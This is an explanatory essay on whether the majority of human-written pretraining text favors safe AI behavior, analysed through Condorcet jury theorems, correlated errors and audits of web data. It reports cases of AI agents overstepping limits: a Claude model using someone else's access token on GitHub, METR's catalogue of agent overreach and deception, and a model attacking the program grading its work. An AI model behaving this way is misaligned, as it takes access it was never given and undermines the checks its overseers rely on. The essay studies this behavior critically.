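# When the majority of human text points toward safe behavior

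## What it means for a body of text to favor safe behavior

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of web pages, books, articles and code, called its corpus. AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models with further training. Many of them now also edit files, send email and run programs on a user's behalf. Most of what they learn comes from things people wrote, so the balance of opinion in the corpus may affect how they behave. Several methods of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, rest on the assumption that what is common in human text is acceptable.

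### From text to conduct

Pretraining is much the longer of the two main stages of training. The model receives the opening of a document and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers call the result a base model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats a base model as a probability distribution over text. Any such distribution also determines the probability of each next word given the words before it, p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁).

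Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages that begin roughly, "I found Marta's password in the shared folder, so I". In 700 of them the writer goes on to tell Marta, in 250 the writer logs in with it, and in 50 something else happens. Training scores each prediction with a penalty of −log p, using the natural logarithm, where p is the probability the model gave to the continuation that actually occurred. The average penalty is lowest, at about 0.75, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If the model instead gives 0.98 to telling Marta and 0.01 to each of the others, the average penalty is about 1.40. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to produce both common and uncommon continuations at roughly their rates in the corpus, though the method of picking a continuation can make the common ones more or less likely. Real passages rarely repeat word for word,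 so the model has to generalize from similar text, and its predictions depend heavily on what counts as similar.

A base model can serve as a crude assistant if it is given a transcript of a user talking to an assistant and continues the assistant's lines. In post-training, developers use many such dialogues to adjust the model so that the assistant's replies better fit their preferences, reinforcing the helpful and accurate ones. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this stage mostly selects and refines one of the many characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If it is about right, the characters developers can choose from come from the pretraining text.

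Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, worry that values added only after pretraining can end up as a thin overlay. In their experiment, they pretrained a model on 500 billion tokens, then post-trained it on 300,000 short conversations. The model was small by current standards, but pretraining also accounts for the vast majority of the data used to train larger models.

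### What counts as safe, and whether there is a right answer

Safe behavior here means conduct that informed people would, on reflection, judge to avoid serious harm, deception and overreach. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the nonprofit evaluator METR of 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, gives working definitions of the last two terms. Overreach is how far beyond its intended scope the agent knowingly went, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it did. METR found elements of both in 25 of the 44 cases.

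Suppose an assistant is asked to update a sales report in a company system, but its account lacks permission. In a shared folder, it finds a text file containing a colleague's password. It could log in as the colleague and finish the job, or it could stop and ask. Asking is the safe choice, even if logging in would hurt nobody, because nobody gave the assistant the colleague's access. If it logs in and then tells the user only that the report is up to date, it also deceives the user.

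Something very close to this happened during a trial inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, according to the February 2026 system card (a developer's account of a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to submit a code change on the website GitHub, where it had no login. The model searched, found a misplaced access token that it was aware belonged to someone else, and used it instead of asking the user to log in. Anthropic called this irresponsible and found such incidents only occasionally.

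Calling one of these acts right assumes that moral questions have correct answers. Jury theorems, the mathematical results on when larger groups decide better (the oldest is Condorcet's, from 1785), rest on a similar assumption, and philosophers have criticized them for it. There is a fact about whether a defendant committed a crime, but it is less obvious that a claim like "an assistant may not borrow a password" can be correct. Some critics deny that political or moral decisions have correct answers at all.

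The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the usual reply. The theorems need a standard that does not depend on the voting process, including the group's size, its deliberation, and the rule for adding up votes. They do not need moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, so a standard that a society has constructed for itself will do, as long as it was constructed before the vote.

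Defining "safe" as what informed people would judge safe on reflection keeps the standard independent of how much text supports it, since nobody has to count web pages to apply it. If "safe" meant whatever most text recommends, the majority could never be wrong and there would be nothing to investigate. Informed people grew up on much the same books and websites that fill the corpus, so their reflection may have the same blind spots. That makes them fallible judges of what is safe, but it does not make the standard circular. On some questions, though not in the password example, informed people from different cultures will stay divided however long they reflect, and there is then no correct answer for the majority of text to match.

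### Four ways to count a majority

Given a standard, one can treat each document as a vote on how to act in a given kind of situation. The vote is the document's implied judgment, which can be right or wrong. This is a rough idealization, since most documents imply nothing about any one question, as a lasagna recipe implies nothing about passwords. Others bear only on a related question. For example, a forum post about where administrators tend to keep their passwords may help someone find a password, but it doesn't address whether they are allowed to use it.

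Even when each text clearly counts for or against safe behavior, "the majority" could mean most of the tokens, documents, authors, or relevant text (the part of the corpus that a model draws on in a given situation). These counts can produce different majorities even in a corpus small enough to check by hand.

A body of text might consist of 150 documents by 63 people. Three bloggers have each written 30 posts of 400 tokens about getting computer work done fast, and in every post they favor using whatever login works. The other 60 people have each written one piece of 1,000 tokens, and all of them favor asking the owner first. Most of their pieces are about lost wallets, borrowed tools and other people's letters. Only 5 are about doing computer work on someone else's behalf, compared with 20 of the blog posts.

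| Unit | For asking | For using the login | Share for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 60,000 | 36,000 | 62.5% |
| Documents | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Authors | 60 | 3 | 95% |
| Relevant documents | 5 | 20 | 20% |

The writers hold the same views in every row. Restricting the count to relevant text still leaves open which unit to use. Among those 25 documents, the bloggers also lead on tokens, 8,000 to 5,000, but if all three of them contributed, a count by author still favors asking, five to three.

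Authors are the natural unit for a claim about human judgment, but pretraining penalizes a model token by token, so a claim about pretraining should naturally count tokens. Anyone who argues from "most people would ask" to "so the model will probably ask" has switched from authors to tokens and needs to explain why the switch is harmless.

Actual corpora make the unit of counting even less clear. The mix that Minder and colleagues used repeats some documents two to seven times, because its compilers wanted more of the text they rated highly, so one document can count several times. A classifier flagged 4.7% of the documents as harmful, counting each only once, while flagged text made up 5.5% of the tokens in training. These figures describe different pools of text, so the gap between them means little. The flags were mostly too harsh. When the team had a stronger model re-check 975 documents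 with the worst score, it confirmed 2.7% as severe and rated 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, spam and chemical safety sheets. The audit did not look for harmful documents that the classifier had missed.

### Describing an act and endorsing it

A history of burglary can describe many break-ins without approving of any. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to classify three million English web pages from three public datasets. A page counted as toxic if it promoted one of five kinds of harm, topical if it discussed the harm without promoting it (as in news, medical advice or scholarship), and safe if it was unrelated to all five.

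Safe pages made up more than 85% of every dataset, but by that definition they contain no view on harmful conduct. A corpus of recipes and football scores would have an even higher share of them. It is more informative to compare the pages that touch on harm. In C4 and FineWeb, which are built from filtered web pages, topical pages outnumber toxic ones by about three to one. In Common Crawl, which is much rawer, toxic pages outnumber topical ones, 4.1% to 3.4%. Sexual content accounts for the difference; without it, topical pages lead by roughly 2.9% to 2.1%. Which kind of page is in the majority therefore depends on how the data is filtered and which harms are counted.

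Whether a body of text counts as favoring safe behavior also depends on how its pages are labeled. Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4 Omni sort pages and checked its work against 491 pages that human experts had labeled. Of the pages it called toxic, 87% were toxic, and it caught 79% of the toxic pages. It had particular trouble with pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it.

Human readers mostly manage that distinction, but it is less clear whether models trained on the text do. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) trained a small language model on insecure code, in one version presented as correct and in another wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model wrote insecure code in 16.7% of tests before this training, 83.3% after training without the warnings, and 76.7% after training with them. The model trained with warnings had learned the whole template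 and included the warning text in every output. Training on plain descriptions of the security flaws, without code, raised the rate to 33.3%.

All these rates are multiples of one thirtieth, so each condition probably had about thirty test prompts. That is too few to show that warnings make no difference, but enough to show that they did not prevent the learning. The experiment covers only code and one short extra round of training on a three-billion-parameter model. There is also evidence that framing affects a model's broader behavior. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which training a model to answer ordinary requests with insecure code made it express hostile aims on unrelated subjects. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had that effect, because the request changed what the code implied about the character writing it.

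This complicates the password case. Any reader of a security course that explains how an intruder exploited a stray password would conclude that such passwords should be left alone. But in pretraining, the course is also another example of someone finding a password and logging in.

### Mostly safe, and safe enough

Even if all of these difficulties went away and every count favored asking, 99 to 1, a model that reproduced the split would still use the password one time in a hundred. Over a hundred independent choices, the chance that it uses the password at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A majority only requires more than half, but an employer would want an assistant with access to the payroll to be reliable to several nines (99.99%, for example). Post-training can shrink the minority share a good deal, but then the safety comes from the post-training, not the count.

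Severity matters as well as frequency, and an average hides it. Anthropic notes that on its own tests, a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time might get a similar middling score for cooperating with misuse to one that always helps sabotage a friend's birthday party. Its main automated audit ran around 100,000 queries built from about 750 scenarios, and the company says a test of this size is certain to miss some very rare failures. The share of safe documents in a body of text is an even cruder average, because it counts a text on stealing passwords the same as a text on stealing nuclear material.

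### Four views of the count

People disagree about how much comfort to take from a corpus in which sound judgments outnumber unsound ones. Optimists argue that if most authors are somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, a great many of them together will be more reliable than any single writer. Others reply that authors share sources, a culture and mistakes, so a million documents may carry no more information than a handful of independent judgments. People who study propaganda and spam worry that anyone able to publish enough copied, coordinated or machine-written text can create a false majority on a topic. Still others think the overall total hardly matters, because a model draws on the text relevant to its situation. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, found that models trained on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs tended to behave like the AIs described.

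## The case for the majority: many mostly sound authors

The optimists' argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who worked out in 1785 when a majority vote is more reliable than the individual voters. If authors resemble his voters, a corpus could favor the right answer more reliably than nearly all of its authors.

### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Condorcet's theorem assumes that the votes are independent, so one person's mistake does not make anyone else's more likely, and that everyone has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

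The probability of exactly k right votes is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways of picking k people from n. The majority is right if k is more than half of n, so its reliability is a sum of such terms:

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 up to n

If three independent voters each have a 60% chance of being right, there is a 21.6% chance that all three are right and a 43.2% chance that exactly two are. The majority therefore has a 64.8% chance of being right, compared with 60% for a single voter.

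To see why more voters help, suppose two join the group. They can change the verdict only if it was decided by one vote and they both vote against it. By the formula above, they are p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one, so adding them makes the group more likely to be right whenever competence is above one half.

The claim about very large groups follows from the law of large numbers. The expected share of correct votes is p, and because the votes are independent, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n. The majority can be wrong only if the share falls at least p − ½ below its expected value. The probability of this is at most p(1 − p)/(n(p − ½)²) by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average. This bound shrinks to zero as n grows.

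At a competence of 0.51, a group of 10,001 should cast about 5,100 correct votes, with a standard deviation of about 50. The majority is wrong only if the count falls at least about 100 below that, which happens roughly 2.3% of the time. List and Goodin (2001) calculated the reliability of smaller groups in *Epistemic Democracy*, and the remaining figures below come from the same formula.

| Competence | 11 votes | 101 votes | 1,001 votes | 10,001 votes |
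|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 75.3% | 97.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.51 | 52.7% | 58.0% | 73.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.49 | 47.3% | 42.0% | 26.3% | 2.3% |

The bottom row is the reverse of the middle row. A difference of two percentage points in individual competence separates a crowd that is right about 98% of the time from one that is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters makes the second crowd even less likely to be right.

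Even a reliable majority can be very narrow. In the 0.51 case the votes will split about 51 to 49, so a model that reproduced the split would still choose wrongly almost half the time. The theorem is about which answer wins the vote, so it helps an AI system only if something in training or afterwards selects the majority answer.

### Crowds of unequal ability

Authors differ in competence, but the result for very large groups still holds if votes are independent and average competence stays above one half by some fixed margin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits results in this family to several papers, including two from 1989, one by Boland and one by Owen, Grofman and Feld.

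Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, gives a version that shows how differences in competence affect the outcome. If r is the average competence and s² is the variance of individual competence, the share of right votes has variance (r(1 − r) − s²)/n when votes are independent. More inequality at the same average therefore makes the outcome more predictable. Hawthorne compares two societies of 1,000 voters. In one, everybody has a competence of 0.55, and the majority has a little under a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. In the other, 550 people are always right and 450 are always wrong, so the average is again 0.55, but the majority is always right.

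The majority can be right even if most people writing in a corpus are guessing. Suppose that out of every 100 authors, 90 flip a coin, 8 are right nine times out of ten, and 2 are always wrong. Their average competence is 0.522. With 10,001 independent votes, the majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time, because the guesses cancel out and the eight well-informed authors outweigh the two who are always wrong.

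When members are not equally competent, adding more of them does not always make the majority more reliable. Take one expert who is right 90% of the time, and add two people who are each right 60% of the time. The majority of the three is right only 79.2% of the time. Adding two more people of the same kind lowers this slightly, to 78.6%. Accuracy then rises as more join, but the group needs more than thirty members to match the expert alone. According to the encyclopedia, if the competence of each new member falls toward one half quickly enough, the reliability of the majority can fall toward one half as well. A forum with one good answer and a dozen weak ones may have the same problem, and many specialized questions have only a handful of pages about them.

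One remedy is to give better judges more weight. In a survey chapter on jury theorems, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann describe the best voting rule for independent voters as a weighted majority in which each voter's weight depends on their competence. When the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the ideal weight is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. The expert then counts about 5.4 times as much as each 60% voter and overrules the first two. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other answer.

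Developers do something loosely similar when they discard low-quality pages or repeat the documents they rate highly. This has the effect a jury theorem describes only if the ratings track soundness on the question at hand, and a well-edited page can still give bad advice about passwords.

### More than two options

Most practical decisions involve more than two options. The assistant that lacks permission to update the sales report could ask the user, ask the colleague, apply for access, log in as the colleague, or give up.

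List and Goodin proved that a version of the theorem still holds. If voters are independent and each is more likely to pick the right option than any particular wrong one, the right option is the most likely to come first, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as the group grows. Each voter's chance of being right can be far below one half. In one of their examples with five options, each voter picks the right one with probability 0.30 and the others with probabilities of 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. The right option comes first 36% of the time with 11 voters, 65% with 51, and 98% with 301. Its chance of winning grows much more slowly when voters are almost as likely to pick a wrong option. With three options at 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the right one comes first only 49% of the time even with 1,001 voters.

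This helps the optimist's case, because people who are wrong are often wrong in different ways. It also gives whoever lists the options a good deal of influence over the result. Suppose 35% of relevant texts favor using the colleague's login, 25% favor asking the user, 20% favor asking the colleague, and 20% favor applying for access. Using the login comes first, although 65% of the texts favor one of the safe options. Grouping the options by whether they use unauthorized access reverses the result. The theorem assumes that exactly one option is right, so when several are acceptable, counting them separately can hide a sound majority.

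### What audits of web text find

This mathematics does not show that authors are competent. The philosopher David Estlund objects that measuring how often voters are right would require the "answer key", and anyone who had one would not need the vote. Hawthorne discusses this objection but thinks a rough estimate may still be possible from things like education and the quality of public debate, much as a biologist can estimate how well a herd of moose will breed without studying each moose.

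In a large group of independent voters, the share who vote correctly will be close to the group's average competence, so a 60–40 split means that this average is about 0.6 if the majority is right or about 0.4 if it is wrong. Deciding between the two takes outside knowledge. Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a theoretical reason to expect the higher figure: people who discover that they are systematically wrong can improve by reversing their judgments. However, their old web pages usually stay unchanged.

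Audits of harmful content are some of the closest evidence available. In their audit of three million web pages, Mendu and colleagues call a page toxic if it promotes a harm and topical if it only discusses one. Under illegal activities, for instance, a guide to committing financial fraud is toxic, while an IBM page explaining ethical hacking is topical.

| Dataset | Toxic, all harms | Topical, all harms | Toxic, illegal activities | Topical, illegal activities |
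|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| C4 | 2.11% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.9% | 2.4% |

Toxic pages are a small minority in every dataset, as the first column shows, but most of the other pages, like the lasagna recipe, contain nothing for or against harm.

The last two columns are closer to the password case and allow a crude estimate of competence. If every topical page about illegal activities counted as a sound vote and every toxic page as an unsound one, competence would be about 0.73 in FineWeb, 0.63 in C4, and 0.43 in Common Crawl. With enough independent pages, the majority would almost always be right in the first two datasets and almost always wrong in the third. The estimate is generous, since a neutral news report about smuggling may not take a side. Still, it suggests that competence varies with how developers filter the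 data and is not safely above one half everywhere.

The balance also varies by subject. On self-inflicted harm, such as suicide and extreme dieting, toxic pages outnumber topical ones in FineWeb, 1.6% to 1.3%, and in Common Crawl, 0.9% to 0.4%. The toxic percentages may be too high. When Mendu and colleagues checked GPT-4 Omni against human experts, the experts agreed with the label on only 59% of the pages it had flagged as toxic in this category. The experts' sample contained just 12 such pages, so the error rate is uncertain.

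Other audits report different basic rates. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, cite a 2021 study by Luccioni and Viviano that found hate speech on 2–6% of Common Crawl pages. Mendu and colleagues put toxic hate and violence at 0.2%, or 1.4% including pages that only discuss the subject. Much of this gap probably comes from different definitions and detection methods. Mendu and colleagues say keyword searches, which the 2021 study used, tend to confuse harmful pages with educational ones.

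Both audits also used small samples. The 2021 audit covered about 1% of the crawl's files. Altemir Marinas and colleagues warn that a sample can miss rare clusters of toxic pages, so they built a search index covering 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text. Mendu and colleagues studied only English text.

A low average does not guarantee mild behavior, either. Mendu and colleagues had six base models continue the openings of web passages. The continuations were toxic 76% of the time after toxic openings and about 10% of the time after openings labeled safe. The team had cut the passages at the points most likely to draw out something harmful, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But the results do show that models trained mostly on harmless text had also learned how to continue harmful text.

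### Absorbing ordinary morality

Some writers think counting toxic pages misses most of what human text teaches. *Alignment By Default?*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, argues that moral standards run through ordinary language. A promise binds the person who makes it, an accusation calls for a response, and making an excuse means admitting there was a standard to break. A model that predicts such exchanges well has to learn how they work, so the essay's author expects it to pick up a rough sense of what people consider reasonable, helpful or harmful. Post-training then selects from what the model has already learned.

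The author accepts that a base model can play a villain as readily as a saint, and that models "inherit all of us", including our habit of cutting corners under pressure. On this reading, when an Anthropic model responded to a rejection by attacking the program that graded its work, it was behaving like a desperate employee. This is still a failure learned from human text, though perhaps a more familiar kind than that of the single-minded machine in older thought experiments.

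This view has gained ground. In an early post, also called *Alignment By Default*, the researcher John Wentworth asked whether a powerful enough system might learn human values without being taught them, and put the chance of this at about 10%. More recently, Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that getting AI to do what people intend is "basically happening", citing evidence from alignment research on language models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* replies that some of the biggest problems remain and that more are coming.

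If the Cosmos essay's account of pretraining is right, base models should contain moral distinctions. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for them in seven base models and the post-trained version of each. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They fed each model about 200 short scenarios per concern and recorded its internal activity as a long list of numbers. They then subtracted the average activity for contrasting scenarios to get a direction for each concern. Finally, they took Reddit posts that people had labeled by concern and measured how far each post's activity pointed in each direction.

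All five concerns were distinguishable in all seven base models. The separation was modest. In the weakest cases, a post about the concern may have outscored a comparison post only a little more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Pushing a model's activity along the direction for one of these concerns also changed its answers to a moral questionnaire, so the model does use these directions. Post-training sharpened the direction for care in one Llama model and blurred all five directions in one Qwen model.

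This is good evidence that moral categories come from pretraining, but weaker evidence of sound judgment, because someone can recognize that a situation involves loyalty and still misjudge what loyalty requires.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested models' judgments of right and wrong directly. The models had to label claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" true or false. When asked outright, the smaller of two Llama base models did barely better than chance on 2,024 such claims, while the larger got about 75% right.

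The team then used a method that needs no human answers. It starts from a few random labels, keeps proposing new ones, and favors those that make the whole set easier for the model to predict and free of contradictions. The resulting labels agreed with human ones at least 81% of the time for all four base models, more often than those from the chatbot versions of the same models. On a second set of everyday moral scenarios, one model went from 67% to 96%. Questions about which outcome is more pleasant or useful remained hard, and two models reached only 60% on them.

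The gap between the smaller Llama's near-chance answers and its 81% both supports and weakens the optimistic case. The model had learned a great deal about ordinary morality from text, but it did not apply much of it when simply asked.

Agreement with human labels is also a limited standard. The first set of items collects crowdsourced opinions, and its creators describe it as a record of what people think, not what they should think. English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain labeled the second set, and its longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum that some of the models may have trained on. If the people surveyed are wrong about something, a model that has learned their view will still score well.

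Alizadeh and colleagues also gave the models 8,094 statements that a particular group has a particular human right. Base models failed to affirm about 12% of them, chatbots about 10%, and the self-consistent labels about 4%. All the models did much better when the statements used "should have" instead of "have". One explanation is that human text describes both the ideal and the many places that fall short of it. A model that doesn't affirm that poor people *have* the right to own property may be describing how they are treated in practice, even if its answer is a poor moral judgment.

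Base models also seem to confuse moral goodness somewhat with other kinds of goodness. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tested three families of models on sentences that varied in morality and, separately, in grammar or economic value. In both the base and post-trained models, the internal measure of moral goodness correlated with the measures of good grammar and high economic value. A model may therefore rate advice to borrow a login as somewhat more moral when the advice is written in flawless prose.

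Models also don't settle on one shared human morality. Reward models score a language model's answers during post-training, and developers usually build them from pretrained language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models and found that their values differed significantly depending on the language model they were built from. This supports the claim that pretraining has a lasting effect, but if all these models had simply absorbed what most people value, their values should be more alike.

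In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of people. The models weighed moral concerns differently from the people and from one another, and more capable models differed more. The comparison included models from most major providers, which normally go through post-training, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from text.

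### What the text leaves out

Even a corpus with no toxic pages could be full of bad advice. The audits look for hatred, crime, self-harm and a few other dangers, but do not measure whether a page's advice is sound. The three bloggers in the earlier example, who favored using whatever login works, could probably have published all 90 of their posts without an auditor flagging any. A toxic share of 4% is therefore compatible with a competence of 0.8 or 0.3 on the password question.

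People who write about a situation are also an unrepresentative sample of those who have been in it, because unusual behavior is more likely to be written about. Suppose 1,000 office workers come across a colleague's password. Of these, 950 leave it alone and tell the colleague, and 50 use it. Only 2% of the first group write about it, because they have little to tell, while 60% of the second group do, perhaps because they got into trouble or are proud of the trick. That makes 19 accounts of leaving the password alone and 30 of using it, so most of the accounts describe misuse even though 95% of the workers behaved well.

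The ratio of sound to unsound authors equals the ratio of sound to unsound people multiplied by a/b, where a is the share of sound people who write and b is the share of unsound people who write. The same applies to judgments. If 60% of people hold the right view, it will still be the minority view in the text if those people are less than two-thirds as likely to write as the rest.

Readers also misjudge people, apparently for a related reason. A small group that posts a lot can easily look like a large one. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 1,090 participants, who consistently and substantially overestimated how many users post such content. The study measured what human readers believe, so it does not show how far a model trained on such posts would be misled.

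Optimists can fairly reply that people who write about unusual misconduct often condemn it. Newspapers report embezzlement because it is both rare and wrong, and the article usually makes clear that it is wrong. If a document's vote is the judgment it implies rather than the act it describes, many of these reports are votes for safe behavior. Of the 30 accounts of using the password, 20 might come from people who regret it, which would make the count 39 to 10 in favor of asking. This argument works as long as the model learns from the regret as well as the act.

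Silence is harder to correct for. Condorcet's theorem assumes that everybody votes. Random abstentions would only make the crowd smaller, but authors do not stay silent at random. They may state a rule less often when it is widely accepted. Someone who thinks it obvious that you ask before using a colleague's account has little reason to write a post saying so, while someone with a clever way around the permission system has something to post about.

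They do still leave traces of it. This is the most useful part of the Cosmos essay's argument because it does not depend on anyone writing the rule down. A worker who emails, "Sorry, I used your login while you were out, I couldn't reach you", has broken the rule and given an excuse, but the apology makes sense only if the worker should have asked.

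## The case from shared error: many texts, few independent judgments

The worker who apologized for using a login and the colleague who got the apology both knew that people should ask first, probably because parents, teachers and employers had told them so. Authors share many such influences, including bad ones. Condorcet's theorem assumes that one author's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, which is seldom true of people who learned from the same sources.

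### Authors who never met

People's judgments can fail to be independent even if they never talk to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, illustrate this with a panel of economists. Late in 2007, a government asks each economist whether a recession is coming, and makes sure that they cannot communicate. If the available evidence makes banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will trust it and give the wrong answer. They may also share a theory, for instance that the prices of certain credit derivatives rarely move together, and all be wrong if it is false. Causes unrelated to the evidence, such as weather that gives everyone a headache, would also link their forecasts.

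Each of these is a common cause, a factor that influences two or more votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, common causes usually make errors cluster. If several economists rely on the same evidence and one of them is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the general principle in 1956. If two things tend to occur together and neither affects the other, they have a common cause, and the link disappears once we hold that cause fixed.

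Web pages often have common causes. Suppose a popular software company publishes a setup guide in which the whole team signs in with one administrator's password. Hundreds of people write tutorials based on the guide. They all test the steps and find that they work, and none of them reads the others' tutorials. Someone counting the tutorials would find hundreds of authors who treat sharing a login as normal, but only the company made a judgment about it. Everyone in this example is honest, though a propagandist could produce the same pattern on purpose.

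### The effective number of votes

Statisticians use the correlation, r, to measure how strongly two votes go together. It is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Suppose two authors are each right 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1. The second is then right 64% of the time when the first is right, and 54% of the time when the first is wrong. A reader who knew both authors might never notice the connection.

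In a large crowd, a connection this weak can matter enormously. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the covariances between them raise the variance of the share of right votes from p(1 − p)/n, its value for independent votes, to

p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

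As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/r. At r = 0.1, 10 votes count as about 5, 100 votes as about 9, and 1,000 votes as 9.9. Another 999,000 would add less than a tenth of a vote. At r = 0.01, the ceiling is 100. If every vote is a copy of the first, r is 1 and any number of votes counts as one.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) similarly concludes that, for numerical estimates, a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) applies the formula above to three AI models that recommend stocks. Measuring r for human authors on moral questions would be much harder, because the measurement requires many questions with known answers.

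Even an exact value of r would not determine how often the majority is right. As Zhang notes, the accuracy of three voters also depends on how often all three are right at once, which the correlations between pairs leave open. The difference can be large. In each of these three groups, every member is right 60% of the time and every pair has a correlation of exactly zero:

| Group of three | All right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
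|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 21.6% | 43.2% | 28.8% | 6.4% | 64.8% |
| Errors bunched together | 12% | 72% | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Errors spread out | 28% | 24% | 48% | 0% | 52% |

In the second group, errors mostly occur one at a time, when the other two judgments outvote the wrong one, or all at once, when the third error makes no difference because two are enough to lose the vote. In the third group, errors often occur in pairs, so the vote is lost more often. The effective number is three in every case. It is a useful warning about large crowds, but finding out how often a crowd is right requires knowing how the errors arise.

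### Copying a leader

In a common model, which Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989, followers sometimes copy a single leader. Suppose the leader and the followers each have a 0.6 probability of being right. Each follower copies the leader's answer with probability c and otherwise judges independently.

When the leader is right, a follower is right with probability c + 0.6(1 − c), which is always above one half. When the leader is wrong, a follower can only be right by judging alone, so the probability is 0.6(1 − c), which falls below one half once c exceeds 1/6. Beyond that point, a huge crowd is right exactly when the leader is right, so its accuracy is also 60%, even though nearly five out of six votes may come from people thinking for themselves.

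Karge (2026, *Bridging Dependence*) shows that any two followers in this model have a correlation of c². At the threshold that is 1/36, or about 0.03, which hardly anyone would notice by comparing two authors. The effective number of votes predicts the crowd's accuracy poorly on either side of the threshold. At c = 0.2 the correlation is 0.04, so a huge crowd counts as 25 votes. Twenty-five independent voters of this competence would be right about 85% of the time, but the crowd is right only 60% of the time. At c = 0.1 the crowd counts as 100 votes, which should make it right about 98% of the time, but its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows because followers are still right 54% of the time when the leader is wrong.

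If a better leader is right 90% of the time and c is above 1/6, the huge crowd is also right 90% of the time. That is much better than any one follower, but worse than a large number of followers would do if they ignored the leader. On the web, an official manual or a much-cited expert may play the leader's role, and the crowd's accuracy then depends mostly on the accuracy of that source.

### Misleading cases

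Authors can also make the same mistake without copying anyone, when the evidence or culture they share misleads them. Suppose each author is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 30% of the time on the rest, the misleading ones, and that votes on any given question are independent. Each author is then right 62% of the time overall.

A huge crowd gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy never rises above 80%. The correlation between two authors' votes is about 0.11, which is the variance in competence across questions (0.0256) divided by the variance of a single vote (0.2356). That correlation limits the crowd to about nine effective votes, which would imply an accuracy of 77%, close to the 80% limit.

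The average does not show where the errors fall. On a misleading question, one author picked at random has a 30% chance of being right, while the majority of a few hundred has almost none. The crowd splits about 70 to 30 whether it is right or wrong, so it looks equally confident in both cases. If each of 1,001 voters were known to have a 70% chance of being right on every question, a split of 701 to 300 would make the majority answer practically certain. With misleading questions included, that split gives odds of only four to one that the majority is right, and a million votes split in the same proportion would not improve them.

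Crowds can even do worse than individuals. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half the questions are easy and half are difficult. Each voter is right 99% of the time on the easy questions and 49% of the time on the difficult ones. A single voter is right 74% of the time overall, but a very large crowd is right only half the time, because a narrow majority almost always gets the difficult questions wrong.

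The table compares these cases with independent voters. Each figure is the probability that the majority is right.

| | 1 vote | 11 votes | 101 votes | 1,001 votes | 10,001 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, competence 0.6 | 60% | 75% | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Followers copying a leader, c = 0.2 | 60% | 72% | 74% | 64% | 60% |
| Misleading cases, 0.7 or 0.3 | 62% | 75% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
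| Easy or difficult, 0.99 or 0.49 | 74% | 74% | 71% | 63% | 51% |

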